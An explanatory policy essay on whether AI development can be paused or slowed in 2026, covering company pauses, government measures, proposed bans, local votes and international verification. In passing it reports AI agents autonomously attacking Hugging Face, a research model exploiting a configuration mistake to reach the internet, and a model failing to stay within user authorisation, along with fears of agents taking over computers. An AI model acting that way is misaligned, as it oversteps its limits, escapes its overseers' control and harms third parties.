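AI companies can interrupt their own work, and in 2026 OpenAI did so twice. On 18 August it announced a pause in some of its reinforcement learning (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026), which lasted two weeks according to Axios. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes OpenAI's concern to an incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the most serious level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

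In the next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that the company tightened its security and cut off internet access for this training before resuming it.

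During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a newer Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

The two pauses show that even a company in fierce competition can interrupt development. But together they lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI's rivals kept working, so they don't show that anyone can stop development or even slow it much. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

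Governments can also interrupt releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). That month the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*). These measures restricted who could use finished models but didn't stop either company from training new ones.

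### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for more than a pause by a single company. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet.

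He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But he thinks that with 2026 models, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon joined his call.

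So far the call is better evidence of what companies are willing to say than of what they can do. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, the one step it could take alone. But evaluators only check how a company behaves and don't slow development, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Amodei's second essay proposes a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress passed such a law, it would test whether development can be slowed.

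President Trump chose a looser arrangement, signing a voluntary accord with six technology companies on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

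### A proposed ban and local votes

A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

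Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, so it hasn't slowed AI development. The bill shows that elected politicians can write a ban with serious penalties, although its definition would cause trouble in court. "Exceeds human cognitive ability" could describe a system that is better than people at everything, or one that is better at mathematics but very bad at running a shop. An American law also couldn't bind a laboratory in Beijing.

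Local voters have had more direct effects. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and nearly all the results went against the industry (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

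These votes show that a town can stop a data centre on its own land, but the developer can usually build somewhere else. They would slow AI only if so many places refused that companies ran short of sites and power. The voters may not have wanted to slow AI, since someone who objects to a higher electricity bill might be happy to have the same data centre in the next state.

### When only one developer stops

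The usual reply to all these efforts is that if one developer holds back, another will do the work. Suppose one company would build AGI in 24 months and its nearest rival in 27. If the leader gives up for good, AGI arrives three months later than it would have. The delay could be shorter if the rival hires the leader's researchers and rents its chips, or longer if the rival had been learning from the leader's products.

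A leading company acting alone can delay AGI by roughly the length of its lead, and so can a leading country. If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, they can agree among themselves to use some of those six months for safety research without falling behind. To delay AGI by five years, they would need China's cooperation.

Amodei's case for treating a pause as infeasible and a slowdown as realistic is weaker for a long slowdown than for a short one. A short slowdown is easier because it needs no foreign agreement, but a long one faces the same obstacle as a pause, since a rival that won't stop probably won't slow down for years either.

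The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the related criticism that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, countries outside the democratic group have to be part of the solution. It recommends a United Nations process to develop ways to check what AI developers do, and an international body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. A universal body would have more legitimacy than a coalition of democracies, but it would probably take years to set up, and the United States and China would both have to accept limits on their strongest companies.

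### What an agreement would have to achieve

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify each other's compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that with the right technical tools, neither country would have to trust the other blindly.

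Inspectors would need those tools for three difficult tasks. They would have to estimate how many advanced chips each country has and find out where they are. They would have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers, without learning its owner's secrets. And they would have to detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

A fixed limit on compute would also become weaker over time. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a training run at the limit would, after four years, match one that uses 64 times as much compute today. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data center. That research might slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, but nobody could count on that.

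Arms control offers some evidence that rivals can agree to limit a technology. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, enemies for four decades, inspected each other's missile sites and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted about 30 years, until the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to verify, because training runs are much harder to count than missiles.

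Temporary restraint can still be valuable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it, so developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. On this view, an agreement that held for ten years and then collapsed would count as a success, even if AGI still arrived later.

By December 2026, the White House had taken only a small first step, agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. But Trump rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

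### Likely unless people choose otherwise

Careful forecasters attach a condition to their dates, as Lifland and colleagues do when they assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. To get an overall probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely such a slowdown is:

P(AGI) = P(no slowdown) × P(AGI if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AGI if slowdown)

Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% without a serious slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 65%. AGI is likely in this example, but people's choices still make a difference of 60 percentage points.

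Someone who calls AGI by 2035 inevitable could be making either of two claims. The first is that a slowdown would make no difference, so the 20% should be close to 100%. That is hard to believe for a technology that depends on so few chip factories. The second is that nobody will seriously try to slow AI development, so the 25% should be close to zero. This is a prediction about politics, and it began to look less safe in 2026, when the heads of the leading companies started asking for limits on themselves.

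The claim that AGI is inevitable is more plausible over a longer period. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 34 years and only a 13% chance of lasting a century. The cost of developing AGI would probably fall in the meantime, making the ban harder to enforce. Someone can reasonably believe both that AGI will probably exist one day and that governments could delay it for decades.

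Even OpenAI's leaders now describe superintelligence as a choice, which is inconsistent with claiming that nobody can prevent it. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far it should exceed human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a passage saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They want rivals to accept the limits too, but didn't say exactly where those limits should be.
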